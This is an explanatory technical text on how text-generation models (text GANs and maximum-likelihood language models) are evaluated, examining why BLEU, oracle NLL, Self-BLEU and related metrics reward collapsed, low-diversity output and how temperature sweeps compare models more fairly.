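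BLEU-5 compares runs of at most five words, which probably explains much of this. A sentence can consist entirely of five-word runs that appear in the reference text and still change topic halfway through. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, degraded text in controlled amounts and found that BLEU-4 did not detect the loss of meaning. In their view, n-gram scores can detect only relatively simple problems with syntax.

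Good writing can also score poorly on BLEU. Budhkar and colleagues note that a grammatical, coherent sentence loses points for any n-gram that the references don't contain. One of the maximum-likelihood samples that Caccia and colleagues printed mentions a "post Brexit strategy", a phrase that never occurs in the training data. They took it as a sign that the model could generalise, but under BLEU the phrase counts as a match only if a sentence in the test set contains it.

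BLEU still has some use despite these faults. A generator that strings words together at random will match few of the longer n-grams and score badly, and BLEU avoids the cost of human judges and the disagreement between them. It isn't especially quick, though. Nguyen notes that the program must compare every generated sentence with the whole reference set, so 10,000 outputs and 10,000 references require 100 million comparisons. Researchers also kept reporting BLEU because earlier papers had reported it. Budhkar and colleagues recognised that a generator repeating one sentence from the corpus would score 100%, but they still used BLEU so that readers could compare the results with earlier text GANs.

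## Why repeating one sequence gets the best score

Oracle NLL and corpus-level BLEU grade text in very different ways, but both grade each output separately and then average the grades. Because of this averaging, a generator can get the best possible score by repeating one sequence, however well each output is graded.

### An average cannot beat its best grade

Let G(x) be the probability that a generator produces text x, and let f(x) be the grade for that text, with higher grades better. The generator's expected score is the average grade, which has an upper limit:

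Σ G(x) f(x) ≤ f(x*)

Here x* is a text with the highest possible grade. Replacing every grade in the sum with f(x*) makes no term smaller, and because the probabilities add up to 1, the new sum is exactly f(x*). The original sum therefore can't exceed f(x*). A generator reaches this limit if it always prints x*, but falls short if it sometimes prints a text with a lower grade.

For oracle NLL, a text's grade is its log-probability under the oracle, so x* is the oracle's most probable sequence. For corpus-level BLEU, x* can be a sentence copied from the reference set, because such a sentence gets the maximum grade of 1. Caccia and colleagues pointed out both cases. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) proves the same result for generative perplexity, a later measure that also averages over separate outputs.

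The proof holds for any grader, human or automated. If expert readers rated sentences from 1 to 5, a generator that repeated one sentence with a rating of 5 would get a perfect average. For this reason, *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) argues that a stronger evaluator does not solve the problem.

A perfect copy of the oracle does not get the best score from the oracle, for the same reason that a biased coin does not usually produce its most probable sequence. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 20 flips is 20 heads, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.51 nats per flip. The coin's actual sequences contain about eight tails, which are less probable than heads, so they average 0.67 nats per flip. A program that always prints 20 heads therefore scores better than the coin, although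 the coin produces that sequence only about once in 27,000 tries.

In the oracle test, when Caccia and colleagues sampled their maximum-likelihood model at a temperature of 0.001, it repeated a single sequence and scored 4.58, much better than the 6.91 of the best text GAN in their comparison. Even lower scores are probably possible, because the model chose the words to which it assigned the highest probability, and the oracle's most probable sequence may be different.

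### How losing entropy improves the score

Oracle NLL is a cross-entropy, so it is the sum of the generator's entropy and its KL divergence from the oracle. With G for the generator and P for the oracle, this gives

H(G, P) = H(G) + KL(G‖P)

A lower score can therefore come from a closer match or from less varied output. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) explain in *Generative Frontiers* that if the divergence stays the same and the entropy falls, generative perplexity improves even though the generator is no closer to the reference distribution.

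In a small invented example, an oracle produces only four sequences, A, B, C and D, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) are 0.916, 1.204, 1.609 and 2.303 nats. A perfect copy of the oracle scores 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 1.280. The table ranks it and four other generators from best score to worst. All figures are in nats per sequence, and lower is better for the score, the divergence and the held-out NLL.

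| Generator | Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Score, H(G, P) | Entropy, H(G) | KL(G‖P) | Held-out NLL, H(P, G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints A | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 | infinite |
| Perfect copy, cooled to a temperature of 0.5 | 0.533, 0.300, 0.133, 0.033 | 1.141 | 1.078 | 0.063 | 1.356 |
| Copy that never prints D | 0.444, 0.333, 0.222, 0 | 1.166 | 1.061 | 0.105 | infinite |
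| Perfect copy | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.280 | 1.280 | 0 | 1.280 |
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.508 | 1.386 | 0.122 | 1.386 |

The generator that always prints A has the best score and the worst divergence. The perfect copy of the oracle has the fourth-best score, behind three generators that match the oracle less closely.

Lowering the sampling temperature of the perfect copy makes it less accurate, raising its divergence from 0 to 0.063. But its entropy falls by 0.201, so its score improves by 0.139. The temperature here applies to the probabilities of whole sequences, not single tokens. A researcher who chose the temperature by oracle NLL would keep lowering it until the model generated only A.

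The uniform generator scores 0.342 worse than the copy that never prints D. Nearly all of that gap, 0.325, comes from the uniform generator's higher entropy. The two generators have almost the same KL(G‖P) from the oracle.

### How little the divergence charges for missing text

Huszár proposed adding an entropy term to the score, which turns it into KL(G‖P). In the example, this moves the generator that always prints A from first place to last. But the copy that never prints D still scores slightly better than the uniform generator, which prints all four sequences.

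Suppose a generator covers a share s of the oracle's distribution in the right proportions and drops the rest. It then produces each remaining text 1/s times as often as the oracle does, so the penalty for leaving text out is KL(G‖P) = −ln s. This is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats for the copy that never prints D, and 0.693 nats for a generator that drops half of the distribution.

That penalty applies once per text, regardless of length. In an oracle test with 20 tokens per sequence, dropping half of the distribution adds only 0.035 nats per token, and dropping 90% adds 0.115. SeqGAN's reported lead over maximum likelihood was 0.30 nats per token, which is more than the penalty for dropping 99% of the distribution. The penalty for missing modes is therefore small on this scale but not zero, although Franca and Tong describe KL(G‖P) as imposing none.

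Oracle NLL lacks even that small penalty. If the dropped half is as probable on average as the remaining half, the generator's entropy falls by 0.693 and its divergence rises by 0.693, so the score stays the same. If the dropped half contains the less probable texts, the score improves.

Held-out NLL reverses the roles of the generator and the data:

H(P, G) = H(P) + KL(P‖G)

The entropy term in held-out NLL is the entropy of the data. As Franca and Tong explain, it is the same for every model compared, so no model can improve its score by becoming less varied. Any difference in held-out NLL reflects a difference in KL(P‖G), and a model that matches the data distribution exactly gets the best possible score.

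Lu, Yu and colleagues (2018) note in *CoT* that KL(P‖G) grows to infinity as a generator's probability for some real text approaches zero. A softmax never gives a word zero probability, so real generators get large but finite values, as the narrow generator did in the earlier example of sports and weather reports.

Held-out NLL penalizes implausible text just as little. A generator that samples from a perfect copy of the real text distribution half of the time and outputs garbage the other half still gives every real text at least half its true probability. Its held-out NLL is therefore at most 0.693 nats per text worse than a perfect copy's, or 0.035 per token over 20 tokens.

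Because each divergence neglects one kind of error, Lu and colleagues trained their CoT model to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the data and the generator from an equal mixture of the two. In the example, it is 0.028 for the uniform generator, 0.036 for the copy that never prints D, and 0.274 for the generator that always prints A, so the uniform generator now ranks ahead of the copy. The mixture's probabilities are unknown for real text, so CoT trains an extra network to estimate them.

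### The oracle's own score as a check

A generator's entropy cannot be higher than its oracle NLL, because KL divergence is never negative. Researchers can use this bound to detect lost diversity. If a generator's samples have a lower oracle NLL than the oracle's own samples, the generator's entropy is lower than the oracle's by at least the difference.

The thresholds from Guo and colleagues are 5.750 per token for sequences of 20 tokens and 4.071 for sequences of 40. *RelGAN* (Nie, Narodytska and Patel, 2019) lists the same values beside the scores of its own text GAN. According to Shi and colleagues, the values are averages over the 10,000 training sequences, so chance should have little effect on them.

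A generator's score can be compared only with the value for the same oracle and sequence length. If one oracle had produced both sets, its first 20 tokens would average 5.750 and its next 20 only 2.392. The oracle may become much more predictable later in a sequence, or the two sets may come from oracles with different random weights.

The maximum-likelihood model of Caccia and colleagues scored 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4, which is below the threshold. The gap of 0.25 per token adds up to 5 nats per sequence, so the model's entropy is equivalent to choosing among at most 1/148 as many equally likely sequences as the oracle does. This assumes that their oracle had the same entropy as the one behind the published value. They did not report the oracle's score on its own samples, and their model's relatively poor score at a temperature of 1 may mean that they used a different oracle.

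Among published text GANs, the model in *Improved Training of Mixture-of-Experts Language GANs* (2023) came very close to the threshold. Its mean score for 20 tokens was 5.835, with a spread of ±0.353 over five training runs. If the spread is a standard deviation, at least one run must have scored below 5.750, because five scores above that value could not vary so much with such a low mean. Any such run would have less entropy than the oracle, although the mean alone suggests a near-perfect copy.

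A generator can score above the threshold whether or not its output is diverse. In the four-sequence example, a generator that always prints C has no diversity, but it passes the check because its score of 1.609 is above the oracle's 1.280. RelGAN's mean score for 20 tokens was 6.680. That score fits a divergence of 0.930 per token if RelGAN's entropy matched the oracle's 5.750, but it also fits a divergence of 3.680 if its entropy was only 3.

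*CoT* shows that a trained generator can pass the check while covering the data poorly. Lu and colleagues give no score for the oracle, but all their models scored far above 5.750. SeqGAN (8.68) and RankGAN (8.37) both had better oracle NLL than maximum likelihood (9.08). The order was reversed on fresh sequences from the oracle, where held-out NLL at the end of training was 8.97 for maximum likelihood, 10.10 for SeqGAN and 11.19 for RankGAN.

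The oracle's own score is also a lower limit for held-out NLL, because H(P, G) cannot be less than H(P). Nie and colleagues measured diversity by the generator's NLL on oracle data, and reported best values of 4.4 for RelGAN and 4.2 for maximum-likelihood training on sequences of 20 tokens. Averages that low are essentially impossible on fresh sequences from an oracle with an entropy of 5.750, so Nie and colleagues most likely computed them on training sequences, which a model can partly memorise. *Improved Training of Mixture-of-Experts Language GANs* describes a similar measure as the NLL of "the synthetic dataset" during training, which is consistent with this explanation. Such a figure is weak evidence of diversity, because a model can lower it by memorising the training set as well as by covering the oracle's distribution.

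BLEU has no equivalent check, because it isn't a cross-entropy and doesn't split into an entropy and a divergence. A perfect copy of real text would get the same average BLEU as real text. LeakGAN scored higher than real news, so its output differed from real news, but we can't tell from the score alone whether the difference was a loss of variety.

### Why a second per-output score does not help

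Adding a second score for each text, such as the variety of its vocabulary, and requiring good averages on both doesn't rule out repetitive generators. Amin and colleagues prove that, for any two per-output scores, a generator with at most two distinct outputs can achieve any optimal trade-off between the averages. A trade-off is optimal if no generator can improve one average without making the other worse.

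Take four invented texts, graded from 0 to 10 on both scores:

| Text | Quality | Word variety |
|---|---|---|
| Weather bulletin | 9 | 2 |
| Travel essay | 7 | 8 |
| Film review | 6 | 5 |
| Experimental poem | 5 | 9 |

A generator that produces all four equally often averages 6.75 for quality and 6 for word variety. Another generator, which produces the weather bulletin a third of the time and the travel essay otherwise, also averages 6 for word variety but 7.67 for quality. On this pair of scores, the generator with two texts is strictly better than the one with four.

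The general proof is geometric. Each possible text is a point on a chart, with quality on one axis and word variety on the other. A generator's average quality and variety also form a point, which is the average of its texts' points, weighted by how often it produces each text. Changing those weights can move the generator's point anywhere within the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the texts' points, but never outside it.

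A generator in the interior of the shape is never optimal, because a nearby point is better on both averages. The optimal trade-offs therefore lie on the boundary, which is made of straight edges that each connect the points for two texts. A generator can reach any point on an edge by mixing those two texts in the right proportion, and it can reach a corner by producing only one text.

The proof assumes a finite number of possible texts, which holds whenever there is a maximum length. Amin and colleagues also prove the case in which researchers set a minimum for one score and optimise the other. This is a linear programming problem with two constraints: the generator must meet the minimum, and its probabilities must add up to 1. It always has an optimal solution that gives at most two texts a probability above zero.

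Adding more scores of the same kind helps very little. By the same geometry, a generator needs at most three distinct texts for three scores, and at most ten for ten. For BLEU-2 through BLEU-5, it needs only one, because a single sentence copied from the references gets the maximum on all four.

This result matters because researchers often evaluate diffusion language models using both generative perplexity and within-text unigram entropy, which measures how evenly each text uses its vocabulary. When texts have a fixed length, both scores are calculated for each output separately, so a generator can reach the best trade-off by repeating two fluent documents with varied vocabulary. Amin and colleagues responded with GROUPEVAL, in which a language model judges outputs in groups.

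The proposition shows that a collapsed generator can get the best score, but it doesn't imply that every generator with good scores has collapsed. If many different texts share the best grade, a varied generator could score equally well. Ordinary training also rarely finds the exact optimum of an evaluation score. But quality-only scores don't measure diversity, so a researcher who uses them to choose between models or sampling temperatures could pick the less varied option.

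The proof also relies on each text having a fixed grade, however often the generator produces it. It doesn't apply to KL(G‖P), because the grade for a text, log [G(x)/P(x)], gets worse as the generator produces that text more often. It doesn't apply to held-out NLL either, because that metric is computed on real texts and depends on the probabilities the generator gives them. Self-BLEU is also excluded, because it compares a generator's sentences with one another, so each sentence's grade depends on the others.

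## Adding a measure of diversity

In 2018, researchers began to report a measure of diversity alongside oracle NLL or BLEU. That year, Zhu and colleagues released Texygen, an open-source platform that trains several text GANs under similar settings and runs the same tests on each. They worried that some published models had only traded diversity for quality, and they knew of no good measure of diversity, so they added two new ones, Self-BLEU for real text and held-out NLL for synthetic sequences. Other groups soon added more measures.

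### Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU compares a generator's sentences with one another. For each generated sentence, the program computes a BLEU score using all the other generated sentences as references, and then it averages the scores:

Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ BLEU(s, S∖{s})

S is the set of generated sentences, and S∖{s} is the same set without the sentence s. A higher value means more overlap and so less variety.

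In the earlier example, generator A printed "the cat sat on the mat" three times. The copies are identical, so A's Self-BLEU-2 is 1. Generator B's three sentences share a few words, such as "the" and "in", but no pair of neighbouring words, so its Self-BLEU-2 is 0. A had scored higher than B on BLEU-2, by 1.00 to 0.90.

Even good text overlaps somewhat in a large collection because real sentences share common phrases, so the sensible target for Self-BLEU is its value for real text. Caccia and colleagues measured a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.24 for real news sentences, almost the same as the sentences' BLEU-5 of 0.23 against the test set. The two values should be close, since both compare real sentences with other real sentences.

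For image captions, however, the same two values were 0.42 and 0.22. The training captions probably resemble one another more than they resemble the test captions, though a difference in the number of references could also contribute. If so, a generator that had learned the training captions well would match them better than the test captions, even without memorising any. That would make the gap Zhu and colleagues found between BLEU on training and test captions weaker evidence of memorised phrases than it appears.

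Self-BLEU also depends on how many sentences the researchers generate, because every extra sentence is another reference that can match. Budhkar and colleagues could not tell from the Texygen paper how many sentences it used, so they chose 1,000 and compared each with the other 999. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, a 2019 study of sampling methods, scored only 1,000 texts because Self-BLEU takes a lot of computation, and compared each with 4,999 others. Values from the two setups are not comparable.

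### What Self-BLEU misses

Montahaei and colleagues point out that Self-BLEU doesn't measure quality, so random text gets an excellent score. Suppose a program generates 1,000 sentences of 20 words, picking every word at random from a vocabulary of 5,000. For any one sentence, the other 999 contain only about 19,000 of the 25 million possible word pairs, so each of its pairs has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of appearing in another sentence. Longer runs of words almost never match.

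Researchers still face this problem with newer models. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) used Self-BLEU to compare sets of language-model responses to the same prompt and noted that many high-temperature samples contained tokens that belong to no natural language. Such tokens lower Self-BLEU, which makes the samples look more diverse.

Self-BLEU can also miss a loss of variety. Semeniuta and colleagues simulated mode collapse by drawing real sentences from fewer and fewer topics. They used a slightly different version of the score, which compares two separate samples from the same source, and it could not detect the missing topics. Real sentences on the same topic do not necessarily share many four-word phrases. Self-BLEU does rise when a generator repeats its wording, as TextGAN's 0.96 on news shows, but a generator could stop writing about half of its subjects without much effect on the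 score.

The official code also had a fault. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, found that it stores the generated sentences from its first evaluation and reuses them as references in later ones. Researchers who evaluate a generator repeatedly during training would therefore be comparing its latest sentences with old ones, so a generator that collapsed after the first evaluation could look more varied than it was.

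After Zhou and colleagues removed the stored references, every model scored 1 on Self-BLEU-2 through Self-BLEU-5. They did not explain why. Most likely, each sentence stayed in its own reference set and so always matched itself perfectly. If so, the repaired program wasn't computing Self-BLEU either. The stored references should not affect a score that researchers calculate only once, after training, but it is unclear how many published scores they did affect.

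One published figure changed without explanation. Zhu and colleagues gave LeakGAN a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.780 on image captions, while Caccia and colleagues list 0.51. The lower value matches a survey that Lu and colleagues, who had also worked on Texygen, published a month after it. The survey repeats Texygen's caption scores for SeqGAN, RankGAN, TextGAN, MaliGAN and maximum likelihood exactly, but all of LeakGAN's are different:

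| LeakGAN's results | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-2 | Self-BLEU-3 | Self-BLEU-4 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, Zhu and colleagues | 0.230 | 0.966 | 0.913 | 0.848 | 0.780 |
| Captions, Lu and colleagues | 0.205 | 0.934 | 0.818 | 0.663 | 0.510 |
| News, Lu and colleagues | 0.271 | 0.938 | 0.821 | 0.668 | 0.510 |

LeakGAN's BLEU changed as well as its Self-BLEU, so Lu and colleagues may have retrained it or evaluated a different version. But its new caption values are also nearly identical to its news values at every n-gram length. No other model's values match this closely across the two datasets. Maximum likelihood, for example, has a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.408 on captions and 0.171 on news. The match could be a coincidence or an error in the table, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

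The change affects how LeakGAN compares with other models. The maximum-likelihood model that Caccia and colleagues tested on captions had a BLEU-5 of 0.21 and a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.38. It has the same BLEU-5 as the later version of LeakGAN and is more varied, so it is the better of the two. It has a lower BLEU-5 than the earlier version but also a lower (more varied) Self-BLEU-5, so neither model is clearly better.

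### Counting distinct n-grams

A measure that takes less compute, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams in a collection by the total number of n-grams. Generator A produced 15 word pairs, of which 5 are distinct, so its distinct-2 is 0.33. All 15 of generator B's pairs are distinct, so its distinct-2 is 1. Calculating distinct-n requires one pass through the text and no references.

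The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) describes such measures as a generalisation of the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. Random words again score very well on both ratios. Both also tend to fall as the amount of text grows, because common words and phrases recur, so researchers have to compare collections of the same size.

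Counting distinct n-grams within each text measures repetition inside that text, not diversity across texts. Nguyen uses sequence repetition, which is one minus the ratio of distinct to total n-grams in a single text, to find texts that keep repeating a phrase. Like a quality-only score, it is computed separately for each output, so a collapsed generator can do well on it. "The cat sat on the mat" contains no repeated word pair, so generator A would get a perfect score even if every output were that sentence.

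Semeniuta and colleagues counted the different 4-grams in samples from several models trained on short English sentences. Samples from SeqGAN-step, their version of SeqGAN with a discriminator that gives feedback after every token, contained 56,200, compared with 43,500 for an ordinary language model. But SeqGAN-step's samples also had a higher perplexity under a separate language model (37.5 compared with 28.7), meaning they were less predictable, so some of the extra 4-grams were probably mistakes.

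### Held-out NLL beside oracle NLL

Generator A would have a terrible held-out NLL, because it gives the sentences about the dog and the bird no probability. Unlike Self-BLEU, held-out NLL compares the generator with real data, so a generator of random text also scores badly.

Held-out NLL can also reveal when a generator loses diversity. When Caccia and colleagues switched their text GAN from maximum likelihood to adversarial training, its held-out NLL jumped immediately. They interpreted this as a sign that adversarial training had sharply reduced the generator's entropy.

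But, as Montahaei and colleagues note, held-out NLL doesn't measure how a generator continues its own text. It also requires computing the generator's probabilities, so Lu and colleagues had to leave out MaskGAN, which learns by filling in missing words.

Researchers usually report held-out NLL beside oracle NLL, but Zhou and colleagues also added the two together to get a single score for the trade-off. They used it to test self-adversarial learning (SAL), which rewards a generator when a new sample looks better than its earlier ones. These are their results for sequences of 20 tokens, where lower is better in every column:

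| Generator | Oracle NLL | Generator's NLL on oracle data | Best sum during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 9.05 | 5.96 | 15.02 |
| SeqGAN | 8.63 | 6.61 | 15.00 |
| RankGAN | 8.42 | 7.14 | 15.01 |
| SAL | 7.71 | 6.58 | 14.29 |

The sums don't exactly match the totals of the other columns, because a generator can reach its best value in each column at a different point in training. SeqGAN and RankGAN did better than maximum likelihood in oracle NLL but worse in the other column, and their best sums are nearly the same as maximum likelihood's. Zhou and colleagues concluded that only SAL had improved the trade-off.

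The middle column probably uses training sequences, since its value for maximum likelihood, 5.96, is far below the 8.97 that *CoT* reported for fresh sequences. RelGAN's diversity figures also seem to use training sequences.

The sum would have a flaw even with fresh sequences. With G for the generator and P for the oracle, it equals

H(G, P) + H(P, G) = H(P) + H(G) + KL(G‖P) + KL(P‖G)

The generator's entropy, H(G), is still part of the score, so a generator can improve its sum by becoming less varied. In the earlier example with four sequences, a perfect copy of the oracle has a sum of 1.280 + 1.280 = 2.560. At a temperature of 0.5, the same copy matches the oracle less closely but has a lower and therefore better sum, 1.141 + 1.356 = 2.497. Reduced variety could also explain part of SAL's lead.

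### Training a new model on the samples

Some generators turn a list of random numbers into a sentence. The probability of a sentence is then an average over every possible list, which is impractical to compute exactly. To compare autoencoders of this kind, Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues (2018), in *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, drew 100,000 sentences from each generator, trained a new language model on them, and measured how well that model predicted real text. If the samples lack a kind of sentence, the new model won't learn to predict it well.

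Semeniuta and colleagues call this the reverse language-model score, and others call it reverse perplexity. The names are easy to confuse because Cífka and colleagues use "reverse cross entropy" for the opposite calculation, which measures quality by using a model trained on real text to score the generated samples.

Cífka and colleagues found that generators with more fluent samples tended to have worse reverse language-model scores. An outside model also predicted some generators' samples more easily than real text, which they took as a clear sign of mode collapse. This check resembles the one that uses an oracle's own score, but it is less conclusive. An oracle is the true source of the data, while an outside model predicts real text imperfectly, so real text's score is higher than its entropy. A generator can therefore score below real text without having less entropy. The generators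 whose samples were easier to predict than real text also tended to be worse at reconstructing input sentences, which supports the mode-collapse interpretation.

In the tests that Semeniuta and colleagues ran with deliberately damaged text, the reverse language-model score got worse when they removed topics, deleted words or swapped words around. The Fréchet distance, which compares whole collections of text, also detected the missing topics. The table shows some of their results for trained generators, with average ratings that people gave to single sentences on a scale from 1 to 5:

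| Generator | Self-BLEU-4 | Reverse language-model score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.210 | 80.3 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN-reinforce | 0.226 | 94.6 | 3.49 |
| SeqGAN-step | 0.207 | 80.7 | 3.27 |
| SeqGAN-rollouts | 0.217 | 106.6 | 2.78 |
| Conv-Deconv | 0.45 | 4,000 | 1.88 |

SeqGAN-reinforce, which gives one reward for each complete sentence, had slightly higher ratings than the ordinary language model but a worse reverse score. Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that it had gained quality but lost a lot of coverage. The difference in ratings is small compared with the variation between training runs, so the loss of coverage is better established than the gain in quality.

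Conv-Deconv, a GAN that produces the whole sentence at once, scored 4,000, which is about the size of the vocabulary. A model that gives every token the same probability would get about that score, so the new model learned practically nothing about real sentences from Conv-Deconv's samples.

Missing topics and garbled sentences both raise the reverse score, so a poor score alone does not identify which problem a model has. SeqGAN-rollouts, which estimates rewards in the same way as the original SeqGAN, has a worse reverse score than SeqGAN-reinforce but a lower Self-BLEU. Its low human rating suggests that poor sentences account for at least part of the difference in reverse scores.

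The score also depends on how well the new model learns and on how many samples it receives. Each evaluation requires training a new model, which Semeniuta and colleagues found took too much computing to do while tuning their generators. A generator that memorised the training set and sampled from it evenly would still get an excellent score.

### Backward BLEU

Shi and colleagues proposed a test of coverage that takes less computation and swaps the roles of generated and test sentences in corpus-level BLEU. Forward BLEU, the usual version, scores generated sentences against the test set. Backward BLEU scores each test sentence against the generated ones, so a real sentence gets a low score if the generator never produces its phrases. Shi and colleagues compare forward BLEU to precision and backward BLEU to recall, and combine them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low.

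Generator A has a backward BLEU-2 of 0.33. The real sentence about the cat scores 1, but the sentences about the dog and the bird score 0 because they share no word pair with A's output. Generator B covers most of the pairs in all three real sentences and scores 0.93. The harmonic means are 0.50 for A and 0.91 for B.

Shi and colleagues tested the measure on image captions:

| Source of the captions | Forward BLEU-5 | Backward BLEU-5 | Harmonic mean |
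|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.434 | 0.508 | 0.468 |
| SeqGAN | 0.439 | 0.469 | 0.454 |
| LeakGAN | 0.632 | 0.506 | 0.562 |
| IRL | 0.542 | 0.609 | 0.574 |
| Real captions | 0.557 | 0.601 | 0.578 |

LeakGAN scored higher than real captions on forward BLEU but well below them on backward BLEU. Shi and colleagues suggest that it had collapsed to safe patterns and missed many others. Its coverage was no better than that of maximum likelihood, but its harmonic mean of the two scores was much higher and close to that of real captions. Its unusually high forward BLEU made up for the missing phrases, so the harmonic mean alone doesn't show the low coverage.

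Backward BLEU is also largely insensitive to how often a generator produces each kind of text. Suppose a third generator produces 1,000 outputs: 997 copies of "the cat sat on the mat" and one copy of each of B's sentences. Its backward BLEU-2 is 0.96, slightly better than B's, because a phrase needs to appear only once among the references to count. Its Self-BLEU-2 of 0.998 does reveal the repetition.

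For similar reasons, garbled sentences don't worsen the score as long as other outputs contain the right phrases. As with Self-BLEU, researchers must generate the same number of sentences from every model.

### Two numbers without a ranking

*Training language GANs from Scratch*, a 2019 paper on a GAN trained without a maximum-likelihood start, concludes that no existing measure is sufficient and that researchers should use several together. But the measures often disagree, as the news results that Caccia and colleagues compiled show. Higher BLEU and lower Self-BLEU count as better:

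| Source of the sentences | BLEU-2 | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-2 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| RankGAN | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| TextGAN | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

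SeqGAN's sentences overlap with one another about as much as real news sentences do, but they contain far fewer five-word phrases from the test set. MaliGAN, which rescales the discriminator's scores before using them as rewards, has slightly lower values on both five-word measures. RankGAN has the same BLEU-5 score as SeqGAN, but its sentences overlap with one another slightly more.

TextGAN, which trains its generator to match features inside the discriminator, scores higher on BLEU-5 than all three of these models. A researcher who looked only at BLEU-5 would choose TextGAN (0.13) over SeqGAN (0.09), even though TextGAN's Self-BLEU-5 is 0.96.

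The two models that score higher than real news on BLEU-5 also produce much more repetitive text. LeakGAN's Self-BLEU-5 is more than twice that of real news, and maximum likelihood at a temperature of 0.8 falls between LeakGAN and real news.

The six models form 15 pairs. In 11 of them, one model has the better BLEU-5 score, which measures quality, and the other has the better Self-BLEU-5 score, which measures diversity. The other four pairs have a clear order. Maximum likelihood beats LeakGAN and TextGAN on both scores, LeakGAN beats TextGAN on both, and SeqGAN ties RankGAN on BLEU-5 and beats it on Self-BLEU-5.

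Ranking models by how close their scores are to those of real news would avoid rewarding extreme values, but the two measures would still favor different models. LeakGAN is closer to real news on BLEU-5, while MaliGAN is closer on Self-BLEU-5. A researcher could still choose between them by deciding how much quality to give up for more diversity, but neither measure determines how much that should be.

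The ranking of models also depends on sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.8, maximum likelihood beats SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN on BLEU-5 but loses to all three on Self-BLEU-5. Lu and colleagues tested a maximum-likelihood model, apparently without lowering the temperature, and it beat all three on both metrics, with a BLEU-5 of 0.133 and a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.171. Lowering the temperature normally raises both scores, but the two groups trained their models separately, so temperature may not explain the whole difference.

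## Comparing models across temperatures

Quality and diversity scores can rank models differently, and both vary with the sampling temperature. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled every model at many temperatures and compared the resulting quality-diversity curves to rank the models.

### Beating text GANs by changing one setting

They first showed how easily an ordinary model can win the oracle test. They trained a maximum-likelihood model on the oracle's sequences, sampled it at three temperatures and compared its scores with those of four published models:

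| Model | Oracle NLL per token |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The maximum-likelihood model has the same parameters in all three rows. It comes last at a temperature of 1 and beats every other model at 0.4. It gets its best score at 0.001, although it then repeats a single sequence. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 improves the score by 3.90, more than twice the gap between SeqGAN and IRL.

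Sampling every model at a temperature of 1 would not make the comparison fair either. A network can learn larger scores for its words, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving the temperature. Two models sampled at 1 may therefore have different "implicit" temperatures, as Caccia and colleagues call them.

The LeakGAN paper suggested that a higher temperature during training leads to more diverse samples. Researchers tested this by training 30 GANs that differed only in their training temperature. The GANs trained at higher temperatures produced less varied text after training, presumably because they had learned larger scores to compensate.

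### How a temperature sweep works

A temperature sweep has four steps:

1. Choose a range of temperatures.
2. Generate a set of texts from each model at each temperature.
3. Compute a quality score and a diversity score for every set, and plot each pair of scores as a point. The points for one model form a curve.
4. Choose a level of diversity, find the temperature at which each model reaches it, and compare the models' quality there. Repeat this at other levels.

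These invented results for two models show why the last step matters:

| Model | Temperature | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| First | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

At a temperature of 1.0, the second model has a higher BLEU-5, but the first model's output is more varied, so neither is clearly better. When both models have a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.40, the first has a BLEU-5 of 0.30 and the second 0.25. At a Self-BLEU-5 of 0.25, their BLEU-5 scores are 0.20 and 0.16. The second model scored higher at temperature 1.0 only because its output was less varied.

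If the second model had scored 0.22 at a temperature of 1.2 and 0.35 at 1.0, it would have led at both levels. If it had scored 0.22 at 1.2 but only 0.25 at 1.0, the curves would have crossed. A researcher who needed varied text would then choose the second model, and one who needed the highest quality would choose the first.

Caccia and colleagues also had to decide where each curve should end. At the diverse end, they did not raise the maximum-likelihood model's temperature above 1. They saw no value in adding entropy, because maximum-likelihood training does not lead a model to underestimate the entropy of real text. They then adjusted the other models' temperatures until those models were about as diverse. They describe this as lowering the temperature, which is probably a slip, because a GAN that has lost diversity needs a higher temperature to regain it.

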